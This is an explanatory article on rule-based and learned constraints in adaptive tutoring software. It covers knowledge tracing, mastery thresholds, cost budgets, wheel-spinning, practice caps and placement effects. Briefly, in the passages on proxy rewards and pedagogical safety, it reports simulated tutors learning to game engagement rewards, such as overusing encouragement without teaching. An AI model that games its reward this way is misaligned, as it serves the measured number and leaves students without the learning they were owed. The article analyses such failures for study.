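# Hard constraints on adaptive tutoring and educational recommender systems

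## How an adaptive tutor chooses the next task, and what a hard constraint adds

An adaptive tutor is software that chooses tasks, hints or explanations for a student based on the student's earlier answers. An educational recommender is software that ranks or suggests learning material, courses or activities for a student. Both take over decisions that teachers otherwise make, such as what a student works on next, when the student moves to a new topic and how much help comes with a task. Schools have used such software for decades. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, reported that their algebra and geometry tutors were in about 150 schools in 14 US states in 1999–2000. Those tutors followed rules that their designers wrote by hand. Some newer tutors learn their rules from data, and others use a language model to talk with the student.

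A hard constraint is a rule that forbids an action regardless of the reward it would bring. For example, a designer might forbid a tutor from setting quadratic equations for students who have not yet mastered linear ones. The guarantees such a rule can provide depend on the other parts of the tutor, which are easiest to understand by following one answer through the system.

### From an answer to an estimate

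When a student solves a linear equation correctly, the software updates its learner model, which is its running estimate of what the student knows. The most common learner model in tutoring systems is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson introduced in *Knowledge tracing* (1994).

BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, with nothing in between. The software cannot observe which is true. It has only right and wrong answers to go on, and these are imperfect evidence, because a student without the skill may guess and a student with it may slip. Four numbers describe each skill:

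- P(L₀), the probability that a student knows the skill before the first task
- P(T), the probability of learning it at each task, for a student who does not yet know it
- P(G), the probability of a right answer without the skill (a guess)
- P(S), the probability of a wrong answer despite the skill (a slip)

Designers usually fit these numbers to the answers of earlier students. Each new answer then changes the estimate in two steps, which Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, set out for their software library of BKT models. Write P(L) for the current estimate. Bayes' theorem gives, after a right answer,

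P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)]

and after a wrong one,

P(L | wrong) = P(L)P(S) / [P(L)P(S) + (1 − P(L))(1 − P(G))].

The model then adds the chance that the student learned the skill from the task itself:

P(L, next) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))P(T).

Standard BKT assumes that students never forget, so a long summer leaves the estimate where it was.

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) fitted BKT to 200 simulated students, a mixture of slow and fast learners. This example uses the values they obtained, which were 0.071 for start, 0.096 for learning, 0.209 for guess and 0.203 for slip. After one right answer, the numerator is 0.071 × 0.797 = 0.057 and the denominator is 0.057 + 0.929 × 0.209 = 0.251, which gives 0.226. The learning step adds 0.774 × 0.096 and brings the estimate to 0.300. The estimates after each of three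 more right answers are as follows.

| Right answer | Estimate before | After the evidence | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.620 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

If the student had got the fourth task wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.891 to 0.708, and the student would have needed two more right answers to raise it above 0.95. Even a wrong answer on the first task raises the estimate, from 0.071 to 0.113, because the learning step adds more than the wrong answer subtracts.

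The usual mastery threshold is 0.95, meaning the software lets a student move on once it estimates a 95% probability that the student knows the skill. In the tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe, a student kept solving problems in a section until the estimate for every skill in it reached 0.95. In the example above, four right answers in a row are enough to reach the threshold.

The 0.95 mastery threshold used with BKT does not carry over to other learner models. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) points out that models built on neural networks estimate the chance that the student's next answer is right, whereas BKT estimates whether the student knows the skill. With the slip rate above, even a student who certainly knows the skill answers correctly only 79.7% of the time, so requiring a 0.95 chance of a right answer would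 hold every student back permanently. Less extreme errors in the threshold give students needless practice or move them on too early.

### From an estimate to a choice

The tutor next needs to know which topics are open. It gets this from a prerequisite graph, a map of which skills a student must learn before which others. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, a proposal for training tutors under constraints, define the open set as every concept v for which

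K(u) ≥ θ for each prerequisite u of v,

where K(u) is the estimated mastery of u and θ is a threshold. If quadratic equations require both linear equations and factorising, a student at 0.97 on linear equations and 0.60 on factorising still cannot get a quadratic. When the estimate for factorising passes the threshold, quadratics open.

Several tasks are usually open at once, and the policy is the rule by which the tutor picks among them. A designer can write the policy by hand: stay on a topic until the estimate reaches 0.95, then take the next open topic in the textbook's order. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which software improves its policy by trial and error. At each step the software has a description of the situation (here, the learner model's estimates), takes an action (a task, a hint, an explanation) and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy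 so as to raise the expected total

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the total includes later rewards, a policy can learn to set a hard task now that pays off three tasks later.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, went beyond BKT and a fixed order with a Python programming tutor that students at ten high schools in Taipei used for about five months in 2025. Plain BKT did not suit the subject. Beginners rarely write a working program at the first attempt, often because of a syntax error, so BKT would have recorded repeated failures and never reached mastery. (With the numbers in the worked example, an unbroken run of wrong answers keeps the estimate near 0.13.)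 The researchers replaced the yes-or-no skill with a continuous measure that depends on a student's initial performance, ceiling and learning speed. A language model estimates how many serious attempts a student needed and how good the student's conversation with the chatbot was, and the tutor uses both to update its own estimates. The tutor chooses a problem from four levels of difficulty by simulating many possible sequences of problems and setting the first problem in the sequence with the best predicted performance. It plans again after the student's next piece of work.

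The tutor's choices depend on the reward it is trained on. Learning is hard to measure from one minute to the next, so designers often use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as completed tasks, right answers or session length. *How It Works*, from the mathematics platform Math Academy, describes a more ambitious aim of selecting tasks to maximise learning per unit of time, but software with this aim still has to estimate learning from what students do on the screen. Training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the measured number, and a student can finish many tasks without learning much.

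An educational recommender offers a list, and the student picks from it. ALEKS, a long-running system for mathematics and other subjects, comes close to this arrangement. According to *Learning Sequences* (2008), it looks for possible states of knowledge that add a single concept to the student's present one, and treats those concepts as the ones the student is ready to learn. The student chooses among them after each assessment (*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, 2015). Because the student chooses, a constraint is weaker in a recommender than in a tutor, where it controls what the student works on. In a recommender it controls only what appears on the list, which the student can ignore.

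### Three strengths of rule

A hard constraint applies at every step and to every student. For a trained policy it means that a forbidden action has a probability of exactly zero:

π(a | s) = 0 whenever action a is outside the allowed set in situation s.

For example, a hard constraint can prevent a tutor from setting a task on dividing fractions while its estimate of the student's mastery of multiplying fractions is below 0.95. A filter can enforce this by removing the forbidden tasks before the policy chooses, so the guarantee holds however well the policy was trained.

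A cost budget limits how much of an unwanted behaviour a policy may show on average. The designer assigns a cost c to each instance, and the policy must keep the expected total within a limit d:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations in the field, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and so fits existing training methods. For example, a school might allow a tutor to reveal the full solution to an average of at most five tasks per student per month.

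A limit on the average can be met even when individual runs differ widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can repeatedly take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. If damage may average at most c units per run, the best policy takes the action each time with probability c/(1 + c). For a budget of five that probability is 5/6, which works out to no damage in about one run in six and ten or more units in another one in six. If the tutor's solutions followed the same pattern, some students would never see one and others would see ten or more, yet the school's average budget would be met exactly. If the limit must hold in every run, the best policy causes five units of damage each time.

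A probabilistic constraint is a condition on the training method. It requires the method to return a rule-breaking policy with at most a stated probability. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), write it as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the policy that method a produces from D, g measures the unwanted behaviour (a value above zero breaks the rule) and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. Their algorithms use one part of the data to find a promising candidate policy and the rest to test its safety. The test uses standard statistical bounds to check whether the evidence that the candidate obeys the rule is strong enough. If it is not, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a policy.

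A school district that retrains its tutor every summer on the past year's records could require, with δ = 0.05, that the new policy not lower the average end-of-unit score of students with reading difficulties. If the records include too few of these students, the new policy fails the test and the district keeps the old one. The guarantee applies to the group's average, so an individual student may still do worse under a policy that passed.

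Terminology varies between authors. Much of the literature uses "chance constraint" or "probabilistic constraint" for a limit on the probability that a single run ever enters an unsafe state. That probability reflects chance events during use, not chance variation in the training data. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such a limit also differs from a cost budget, although a budget on a suitably chosen cost can imply it.

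A tutor can combine rules of different strengths. In MC-CPO, prerequisites are a hard constraint, while cost budgets limit three other faults: too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning. In a simulation with five concepts in a chain, the trained policy could not break a prerequisite. An action that earned engagement but taught nothing was always available, and only the budgets restrained its use. The policy still chose it with a probability of about 0.30, averaged over ten training runs that differed widely, compared with 0.93 without constraints. Olukola and Rahimi set the budgets as a fraction of the cost that an unconstrained tutor incurred, so a tutor that meets them improves on the unconstrained one but may not be good enough for a classroom.

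### Why a penalty in the reward is weaker

The simplest way to discourage an unwanted action is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it occurs. In the smallest test case in *MC-CPO*, one action earns an engagement reward of 1 and teaches nothing, and the other earns 0.6 and moves the student forward. With a penalty of 0.3, the first action still scores higher, at 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 reverses the order. But if a redesign of the software doubles the engagement from the first action, its score rises to 1.5 with the same penalty, and it ranks first again. A hard constraint would still rule out that action after the redesign.

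Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. The size of the penalty determines how much progress on the goal offsets a violation, but not how many violations will remain. A designer who wants a particular level of violations has to train the model, measure the violations, adjust the penalty and train again. In one of their examples, about the size of a neural network, this took seven full training runs.

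Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°. If we replace the limit with a penalty of c times sin x, every c below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives 0°, where cos x is largest. Constrained training avoids fixing c in advance. The most common method raises the penalty's weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and a penalty is enough for a tutor that should mildly favour variety in its tasks.

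Simulation experiments also suggest that adjusting the reward may not produce the intended behaviour. Thomas and colleagues trained a policy to set insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, using a reward that penalised low blood sugar. The standard method still often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. Their own method, which used a probabilistic constraint, never did so in 200 trials. In Olukola and Rahimi's simulated tutor with 25 concepts, adding a reward term for gains in mastery made no visible difference at any of five weights between 0.05 and 5. The gain from a single task was close to zero, so the term added almost nothing to the reward. This problem is specific to that term, and a penalty on something more frequent might have worked better.

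### A rule can hold exactly and still fail the student

A prerequisite rule compares an estimate with a threshold, and the estimate can be wrong. The worked example used one set of numbers for slow and fast learners together. Doroudi and Brunskill gave their simulated slow learners a starting probability of 0, a learning probability of 0.05, and guess and slip rates of 0.2. With those numbers, four right answers in a row raise the estimate to only 0.84, compared with 0.97 under the shared numbers. A tutor that relies on the shared numbers opens the next topic without breaking the rule, even though about one in six slow learners with that record does not know the skill. The estimate can also be too low. If the Taipei tutor had combined plain BKT with a strict prerequisite rule, the rule would have kept nearly everyone on the first topic.

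Olukola and Rahimi list this dependence on estimated mastery as a limitation. When they added random noise to the estimates in their simulation, the tutor lost less than 0.4% of its reward and stayed within its budgets. This is only mildly reassuring, because random noise raises estimates about as often as it lowers them, whereas a model with the wrong learning rate overrates the same students every time. The test also measured the tutor's reward and compliance, neither of which would show that a student had moved on too early.

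A hard constraint may rest on wrong prerequisites. Olukola and Rahimi derived a prerequisite graph for Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, from its curriculum and difficulty labels, placing easy material before medium and medium before hard within each topic. That order is a reasonable guess, but a harder exercise does not always depend on the easier one. When it does not, the constraint keeps students from exercises they could have managed. This affects slow learners more, because their choice of tasks stays narrow for longer.

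A rule may also not cover the harmful behaviour at all. In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained a simulated tutor to increase engagement. It came to rely heavily on messages of encouragement, which raised engagement more than any other action but added nothing to mastery. Encouragement has no prerequisites, so a prerequisite rule allows any amount of it. The designer needs a separate rule that limits how often the tutor may offer encouragement instead of work.

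## When the software lets a student move on

A tutor that waits for mastery can still move a student on before the student knows the skill, or hold a student back with practice that no longer teaches anything. Raising the mastery threshold makes early moves rarer but adds surplus practice, and lowering it does the reverse. How bad the trade-off is depends on how well the learner model fits each student.

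### Moving on too early

The tutor in the worked example moved a slow learner on after four right answers in a row, when the chance that the student knew the skill was only 0.84. A fifth right answer would have raised it to 0.96. For a fast learner, who has a 0.3 chance of learning the skill at each task, four right answers are enough, because they raise the chance that the student knows the skill to 0.99.

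Fewer than 1% of these slow learners would get the first four tasks right. Most take much longer to reach the threshold, and most of those have learned the skill by then. To measure how often students move on too early, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners, who practised a single skill until a given rule let them move on. Surplus tasks are those a student did after learning the skill.

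| Rule for moving on | Slow learners released without the skill | Fast learners released without the skill | Average surplus tasks, slow | Average surplus tasks, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, one set of numbers for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT, each group's own numbers | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

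With one set of numbers for everyone, the error rate across both groups is 2.9%, well below the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 allows. Nearly all the errors fall on slow learners, but a designer who checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong. If errors were independent across skills, about two-thirds of slow learners would have missed at least one skill after 20, compared with about 6% of fast learners.

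Giving slow and fast learners separate BKT parameters nearly closes the gap between them, but a tutor has no advance measure of how fast a new student learns. Even with shared parameters, BKT does far better than giving everyone the same number of tasks. A fixed number would require about 46 surplus tasks per student to make the gap equally small.

A rule that counts right answers in a row needs no learner model, so it is easy to state and check. ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, has used three in a row. Longer runs require more practice from students who already know the skill but sometimes slip. A student who slips one time in five needs 4.8 tasks on average to get three in a row and 10.3 to get five. Doroudi and Brunskill cite a finding from Khan Academy, another learning platform, that even with a rule of ten in a row, students who took longer to get there were more likely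 to miss the next question than students who managed it immediately.

Programming mistakes can also make the software move students on too early. Zhang and MacLellan (2021), in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, tested a fractions tutor on 30 simulated students, which were programs that learn arithmetic from examples and feedback. On one skill, BKT began moving students on at the fourth task, although 77% of answers at the third had been wrong. Because of a bug, the software updated its estimates for every skill in a type of problem whenever a student completed one step. Workshops at Carnegie Mellon University had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the bug.

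### When students learn gradually

Doroudi and Brunskill also tried BKT on simulated students who do not learn a skill all at once but improve a little with each task, according to the additive factor model. For a single skill, the model is

P(right answer on task i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi)),

where θ is the student's ability and γ is the learning rate. The average ability was −2, and the learning rate was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. A typical slow learner therefore starts with about a 12% chance of a right answer, reaches 50% after 40 tasks and reaches 95% after 99.

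When BKT declared mastery, slow learners had on average a 49% chance of getting the next task right, and fast learners 60%. Fitting BKT to each group separately did not help (45% and 56%). The problem is the slip rate, the chance that a student who knows a skill still gets a task wrong. BKT has no state for a half-learned skill, so the fitting procedure treats it as a known skill with frequent slips, and estimated slip rates between 0.41 and 0.45. At those rates, a student who gets half the tasks right looks much like one who has mastered the skill. Designers can guard against this by limiting the slip rate during fitting. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at 0.3.

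Requiring five right answers in a row did somewhat better, at 67% for slow learners and 76% for fast ones. Only a rule based on the additive factor model itself brought both groups to the target of 95%. But if students learn all at once, as BKT assumes, that rule gives slow learners an average of 19.4 surplus tasks, almost four times as many as BKT does.

Corbett and Anderson warned of this problem when they introduced BKT in 1994. In their data, students who made many errors got more practice than others but still less than they needed, and they did worse on the test than the model predicted. Students who made few errors got more practice than they needed. Adjusting the model's parameters to each student's error rate improved its predictions of test scores. But in later experiments with the adjusted model, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though nearly all students had mastered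 the material by the model's estimate. The simulations produce the same pattern when the learning model is wrong, although the pattern in these real students could have other explanations.

### What a higher threshold gains

The best evidence on thresholds from real students comes from ALEKS, the system in which students choose among the topics they are ready to learn. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which four ALEKS developers compared two thresholds between April 2023 and November 2024. ALEKS keeps a score for each topic. A right answer adds one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and a wrong answer usually subtracts one. The high threshold is five points, which a student can reach with three right answers in a row. The low threshold is three points, which a student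 can reach with two right answers in a row. Each time a student started a topic, the software had a 5% chance of assigning the high threshold at random and a 5% chance of assigning the low one.

Over almost 33 million attempts at a topic, students mastered 78.9% of topics under the high threshold and 80.9% under the low one. The high threshold took 6.6 minutes on average, compared with 5.1 for the low one. Across 1.4 million later test questions on mastered topics, students who had met the high threshold were more likely to answer correctly, but the difference was under three percentage points in the first week and under two after several weeks, when students got about 60% of the questions right.

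For a student who works through 100 topics, the high threshold adds about two and a half hours. Several weeks later, the student remembers one or two more out of every 100 mastered topics but has mastered about two fewer, so the effects roughly cancel. The true benefit of the extra practice may be even smaller, because the high threshold excludes some weaker students from the comparison.

The high threshold helped students more when they began a topic with a wrong answer. Their advantage was over four points at first, though it also shrank with time. The high threshold also helped more on harder topics than on easy ones. This suggests raising the threshold selectively, and Matayoshi and colleagues propose making it easier to pass for students who start with right answers.

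The ALEKS experiment tested memory of the same topic, but not whether students did better on the next one, which is the main reason for a prerequisite rule. Zhang and colleagues studied this in Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Rori did not enforce mastery, so students at every level of knowledge went on to the next lesson. Those who finished a lesson with a BKT estimate of 0.98 or more got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. Once the researchers allowed for differences between students and between problems, the gap fell from 14 points to about four, so most of the raw gap probably reflects stronger students doing well in both lessons. Zhang and colleagues suggest 0.98 as a better threshold than 0.95, but their data are correlational, and they call for causal studies.

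### Students who never reach the threshold

Some students keep practising a skill without mastering it. In *Wheel-Spinning*, Beck and Gong (2013) named this after a car stuck in snow or mud with its wheels turning. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill if the student had not mastered it after ten tasks. By this measure, students were wheel-spinning in about 31% of student-skill pairs in an algebra tutor and about 38% in ASSISTments.

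Standard BKT cannot represent a student who is stuck, because it gives students the same chance of learning at the thirtieth task as at the first. In the model, every student learns eventually and more practice is always the right response. But a cutoff of ten tasks also flags students who are merely slow. If the chance of learning is 0.05 per task, 60% of students still lack the skill after ten tasks and 8% after fifty. Better detectors also use hint requests and time spent. In ASSISTments, after three tasks, they could separate students who would go on to wheel-spin from those who would persist and succeed.

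Repeating the same kind of task may make matters worse. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2014) studied Filipino students who used a tutor on scatterplots. They linked wheel-spinning to confusion and found no causal link to boredom. The results also suggested that wheel-spinning leads students to game the system, exploiting hints and feedback to get answers without doing the work. An animated helper had no effect on wheel-spinning. The causal claims are tentative because they rest on classroom observations, but a confused student plausibly needs a different explanation more than another task.

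Stuck students also slow other students down. According to the Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning*, their answers lower the learning rates that designers estimate for a whole population. If the rate is too low, the tutor raises its estimates of what other students know too slowly and gives them unnecessary practice.

### Caps on practice

Many tutors cap the practice a stuck student does before moving on. About half a million US students use MATHia, a mathematics tutor that succeeded Cognitive Tutor. It moves a student to the next section once the student has mastered every skill in the current one or has done a preset maximum number of problems (Almoubayyed, Fancsali and Ritter, 2023, *Generalizing Predictive Models of Reading Ability in Adaptive Mathematics Software*).

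*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) analysed the records of 4,460 students from 18 high schools that used Cognitive Tutor in a two-year randomised trial. Of the about 233,000 sections that students worked on, 83% ended in mastery. In 14%, the student ran out of problems and the software moved them on without mastery. Teachers moved students out of a section in only 1.3% of cases, and the rest were unfinished when the student stopped using the software.

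A cap on the number of problems turns the mastery requirement from a hard constraint into a soft one. If a student reaches the cap before mastering the section, the software has to break one of the two rules. Cognitive Tutor dropped the mastery requirement, so the student started the next section without skills it might require.

ALEKS takes a milder approach, suggesting that the student try another topic after five wrong answers in a row. This happened in a little over 2% of attempts. But a student who alternates between right and wrong answers can stay stuck without ever getting the suggestion, because they gain a point and then lose it again, reaching neither the mastery threshold nor five wrong answers in a row.

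### Teachers who move students on

Teachers using Cognitive Tutor could move a student to any section, whatever the software's estimate. Israni and colleagues found that some teachers moved students who had fallen behind. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already left the section. Other teachers moved a whole class on the same day, or took almost every student out of a particular section. Moves were more common in the second half of the school year, perhaps because state examinations were approaching. Differences between schools explained 30% of the variation in the first year and 43% in the second, while differences between students explained 3% and 1%. School policy thus seems to have mattered much more than a teacher's view of an individual student.

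Students whom a teacher had moved at least once scored 0.15 SD lower on the final algebra test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. That gap is about three-quarters the size of the software's benefit in its second year. However, the trial did not randomise these moves, and teachers may have moved students whose struggles did not show in earlier test scores. Israni and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor as important as the earlier test score could account for most of the difference. The estimated effect also varied widely between classrooms and was positive in some.

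Other results from the same trial make it harder to attribute the software's benefit to strict mastery. The software raised scores not in the first year but in the second, when students mastered fewer of their sections (81% instead of 85%), teachers moved students more often, and many schools changed the order of topics. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, found that students who were more likely to master their sections may have benefited less from the software than others. This may be because students who master nearly everything already knew much of it. The trial does not show how much of the software's benefit comes from holding students in a section until they master it.

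### Candidate rules and their costs

A minimum-evidence rule does not let the tutor open a dependent topic based on the estimate alone. For example, the student might also need at least five answers on the skill itself, with the last three correct. Because the rule counts answers directly, it still works when the learner model's numbers are wrong or the code has a bug like the one in the fractions tutor.

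A stricter rule gives extra practice to students who already know the skill. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, replacing BKT with a rule requiring five right answers in a row cut the share of slow learners released too early from 5.5% to 0.4%, but added about five surplus tasks per skill for everyone. The ALEKS results suggest that the gain in memory may not justify a stricter rule for all students.

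A designer could instead require more evidence only from students who start a topic with a wrong answer. In ALEKS, the high threshold added 1.7 minutes per topic for these students. However, this rule would miss students who guess the first answer correctly. With a guess rate of 0.2, that is one in five students without the skill. Students may also resent getting more work when they make mistakes. *When the Finish Line Moves* (2026) studies a school mathematics platform where teachers decide whether a wrong answer brings an additional, similar problem.

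Under a maximum-attempts rule, if a student hasn't mastered a skill after a fixed number of tasks, the tutor stops setting tasks on that skill and calls the teacher. The rule needs to limit total tasks as well as wrong answers in a row, because the second limit alone would miss a student who alternates between right and wrong answers.

This rule takes teachers' time. If a tutor called the teacher after ten tasks without mastery, there would be eight to ten calls per skill in a class of 25, based on Beck and Gong's figures, which is more than any teacher could answer properly. Calling whenever a student reached the cap would mean three or four calls per section, at the rate in Cognitive Tutor. Calling after five wrong answers in a row would mean about one call for every two topics, at the rate in ALEKS. The comparison is rough because these systems divide their material differently, but it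 shows that the number of calls depends heavily on the trigger. A later trigger saves teachers' time but leaves stuck students practising for longer.

The rule must also state what the student does until the teacher comes. The tutor can offer topics that do not depend on the missing skill or, if there are none, review of earlier work. It should not open the next topic that requires the skill, because that would recreate the cap in Cognitive Tutor.

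The evidence does not justify forbidding teachers to move students on. A teacher may know that a student learned the skill on paper, or that the class needs a topic before an examination. A narrower rule would forbid the software to record a skill as mastered just because a teacher or a cap moved the student past it. The software could return to the skill later, and the teacher could see which students had gaps. Later topics that require the skill would stay closed until the student mastered it or the teacher opened them by hand. In a class that moves together toward an examination, the teacher might have to open many topics this way, and returning to skipped skills would take time from new material.

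## How placement by software can fix a student's level

A mastery threshold controls when a student moves from one skill to the next. Placement is a bigger decision because it sets which year's material the student works on. A low placement that lasts amounts to tracking, which means placing students in separate levels or courses by measured attainment, even if the school never decided to track students.

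### How a level confirms itself

Teach to One, a mathematics programme for US middle schools, has the parts needed for such a loop. *Final Impact Results From the i3 Implementation of Teach to One* (Ready, Conn and colleagues, 2019) describes its daily cycle. A test at the start of the year profiles each student on about 300 skills, and an algorithm uses the profile to choose each day's material. The student ends the day with a short quiz on that material, and the result updates the profile and determines the next day's work.

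Suppose a seventh-grader does badly on the first test because of illness. A programme of this kind could then hold the student back as follows:

1. The test result puts the student at fifth-grade level.
2. The software sets fifth-grade material.
3. The quizzes cover only that material, so the student has no chance to show any sixth- or seventh-grade skills.
4. The estimates for those skills stay low, and the software sets more fifth-grade material.

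The student can still move up a level by clearing the lower skills one at a time, including those already learned. In a tutor that uses BKT with the numbers from the earlier example, each known skill takes at least four tasks to clear, so clearing 50 takes at least 200 tasks.

A level can also persist when the first test was accurate. A student who starts seventh grade two years behind and covers one year's material per year is still two years behind at the end of eighth grade. To catch up by then, the student would have to cover four years' material in two.

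Placement can change the test scores used to decide a student's next placement, and researchers who study placement have to account for this. From 2010, the school district in Wake County, North Carolina, assigned students to faster or slower mathematics courses using an algorithm's prediction of their chance of passing an algebra test. The algorithm recalculates the prediction every year from new test scores, which the student's earlier placement may have changed. *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) therefore used only predictions made before the policy could affect a student.

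Comparing students just above and just below the cutoff showed no clear effect of the faster courses on test scores. At least for these students, placement did not visibly feed back into the prediction. It mattered instead because courses are taken in order. Students whom the cutoff moved into the faster track in seventh grade became over 30 percentage points more likely to take and pass geometry in ninth grade. They also had more effective teachers, and classmates whose earlier scores were 1.2 to 1.3 SD higher.

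Short-term grouping uses the same kind of data but does much less damage when the data are wrong. If a tutor gathers six students for two days of practice on adding fractions and then returns them to the class's lesson, a student grouped by mistake loses two days. A fixed end to the placement and continued access to the class's material protect the student. Frequent regrouping alone does not prevent tracking. Teach to One gives students new assignments every day, yet a student could get below-grade work on most days.

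### The case for easier material

Students learn little from work far beyond them. *Unlocking Algebra*, a report by the US education nonprofit TNTP, used records of 2,207 Algebra I students on an online platform from the developer of Teach to One. Almost half started the course with only about a third of the algebra-related skills from earlier grades. For each new skill, the analysts identified up to three earlier skills that best predicted success. Students with gaps who had none of these key skills, and few earlier skills overall, passed 13% of their attempts at an Algebra I skill. Those who had all the key skills passed 58%.

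School systems that moved everyone into harder courses also had poor results. Dougherty and colleagues report that when Chicago required algebra for all ninth-graders in 1997, test scores did not improve overall and grades fell, and that a push for eighth-grade algebra in California lowered tenth-grade test scores. *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra* examined two North Carolina districts that moved many students into algebra earlier. The change hurt course performance most among the students with the weakest skills.

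TNTP's analysts also simulated a year of extra practice in which each student made 50 attempts at a skill. Students who worked straight through a lower grade's material gained 12 skills, and students who did only Algebra I work gained 14. Students who got the most advanced skills they were ready for, from any grade, gained 25. The simulation favours this last approach, which chose tasks by the share of key skills a student had, because the formula for predicting success used the same share. It was also the only approach that let students retry a skill they had failed. The result supports filling specific gaps more than sending a student back a whole grade.

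### The case for grade-level work

Students cannot learn material they never see, and a slower course does not necessarily fill the gaps that led to the placement. *When Should Students Take Algebra?* (Blad, 2026) reports a study of 55,000 US students by the testing company NWEA. Students in the bottom half on a seventh-grade test got about the same algebra scores whether they took the course in eighth or ninth grade. Students who were ready in seventh grade scored higher if they took algebra in eighth, but about a quarter of those with access to the course waited.

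The study did not assign students at random, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. *The Causal Effects of Advanced Mathematics Coursework* (2018), which has a stronger design, found a similar result for students near placement cutoffs. It compared students on either side of the cutoffs in several hundred California schools and found that the advanced course raised later achievement by about 0.10 SD. Restricting access also lowers later enrolment in advanced courses. According to *Adoption Windows and Reform*, this enrolment fell by two to three percentage points in California districts that sharply cut eighth-grade algebra.

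All this evidence concerns whole courses, which differ in classmates and teachers as well as material. It suggests that harder work helps students who are nearly ready for it and can harm those who are far from ready, while easier work helps only if it teaches the missing skills.

### Programmes that take opposite approaches

Teach to One lets students work below grade level until they have closed their gaps. Ready and colleagues compared five schools that used it in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with 16 similar schools in the same district from 2015 to 2018. The estimated effect on state test scores over the three years combined was −0.08 SD, which was not statistically significant. The 95% range, from about −0.19 to 0.04, is consistent with anything from a modest loss to a small gain.

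State tests cover grade-level material, so they may miss progress on earlier skills. *‘Teach to One’ Personalized-Learning Model Has No Effect on Students’ Math Scores* (Herold, 2019) describes a second study, of 14 schools, that used a test spanning several grades. Students who stayed in the programme for three years gained about 23% more than a national reference group. This comparison was weaker than the one in Elizabeth, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Both results would make sense if students caught up on earlier material but got no further in grade-level material.

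Zearn, a nonprofit with its own mathematics software, keeps students on grade-level lessons and adds help with earlier skills when they need it. TNTP's *Accelerate, Don't Remediate* calls this acceleration, as opposed to remediation, which reviews all the content students missed. Zearn's *Catching Up and Moving Forward* analysed records of 600,000 students and found that struggling students completed twice as many grade-level lessons with acceleration as with remediation. But counting grade-level lessons favours the approach that assigns more of them, and the count comes from Zearn's own software.

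*Efficacy of Zearn Math* (2023), from the US government's Institute of Education Sciences, stated that no rigorous, sufficiently large evaluation had yet shown that the programme helps students. The institute funded a randomised trial in 64 Texas elementary schools that was due to end in September 2026. The trial compares Zearn with ordinary teaching, so it will not show whether grade-level work is more effective than below-grade work within the same software.

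### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The best-documented case of software that labels students is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. It did not set tasks or assign courses. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system used over 40 inputs, including race, gender, family income and test scores. Schools received a list with a green, yellow or red label beside each student's name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

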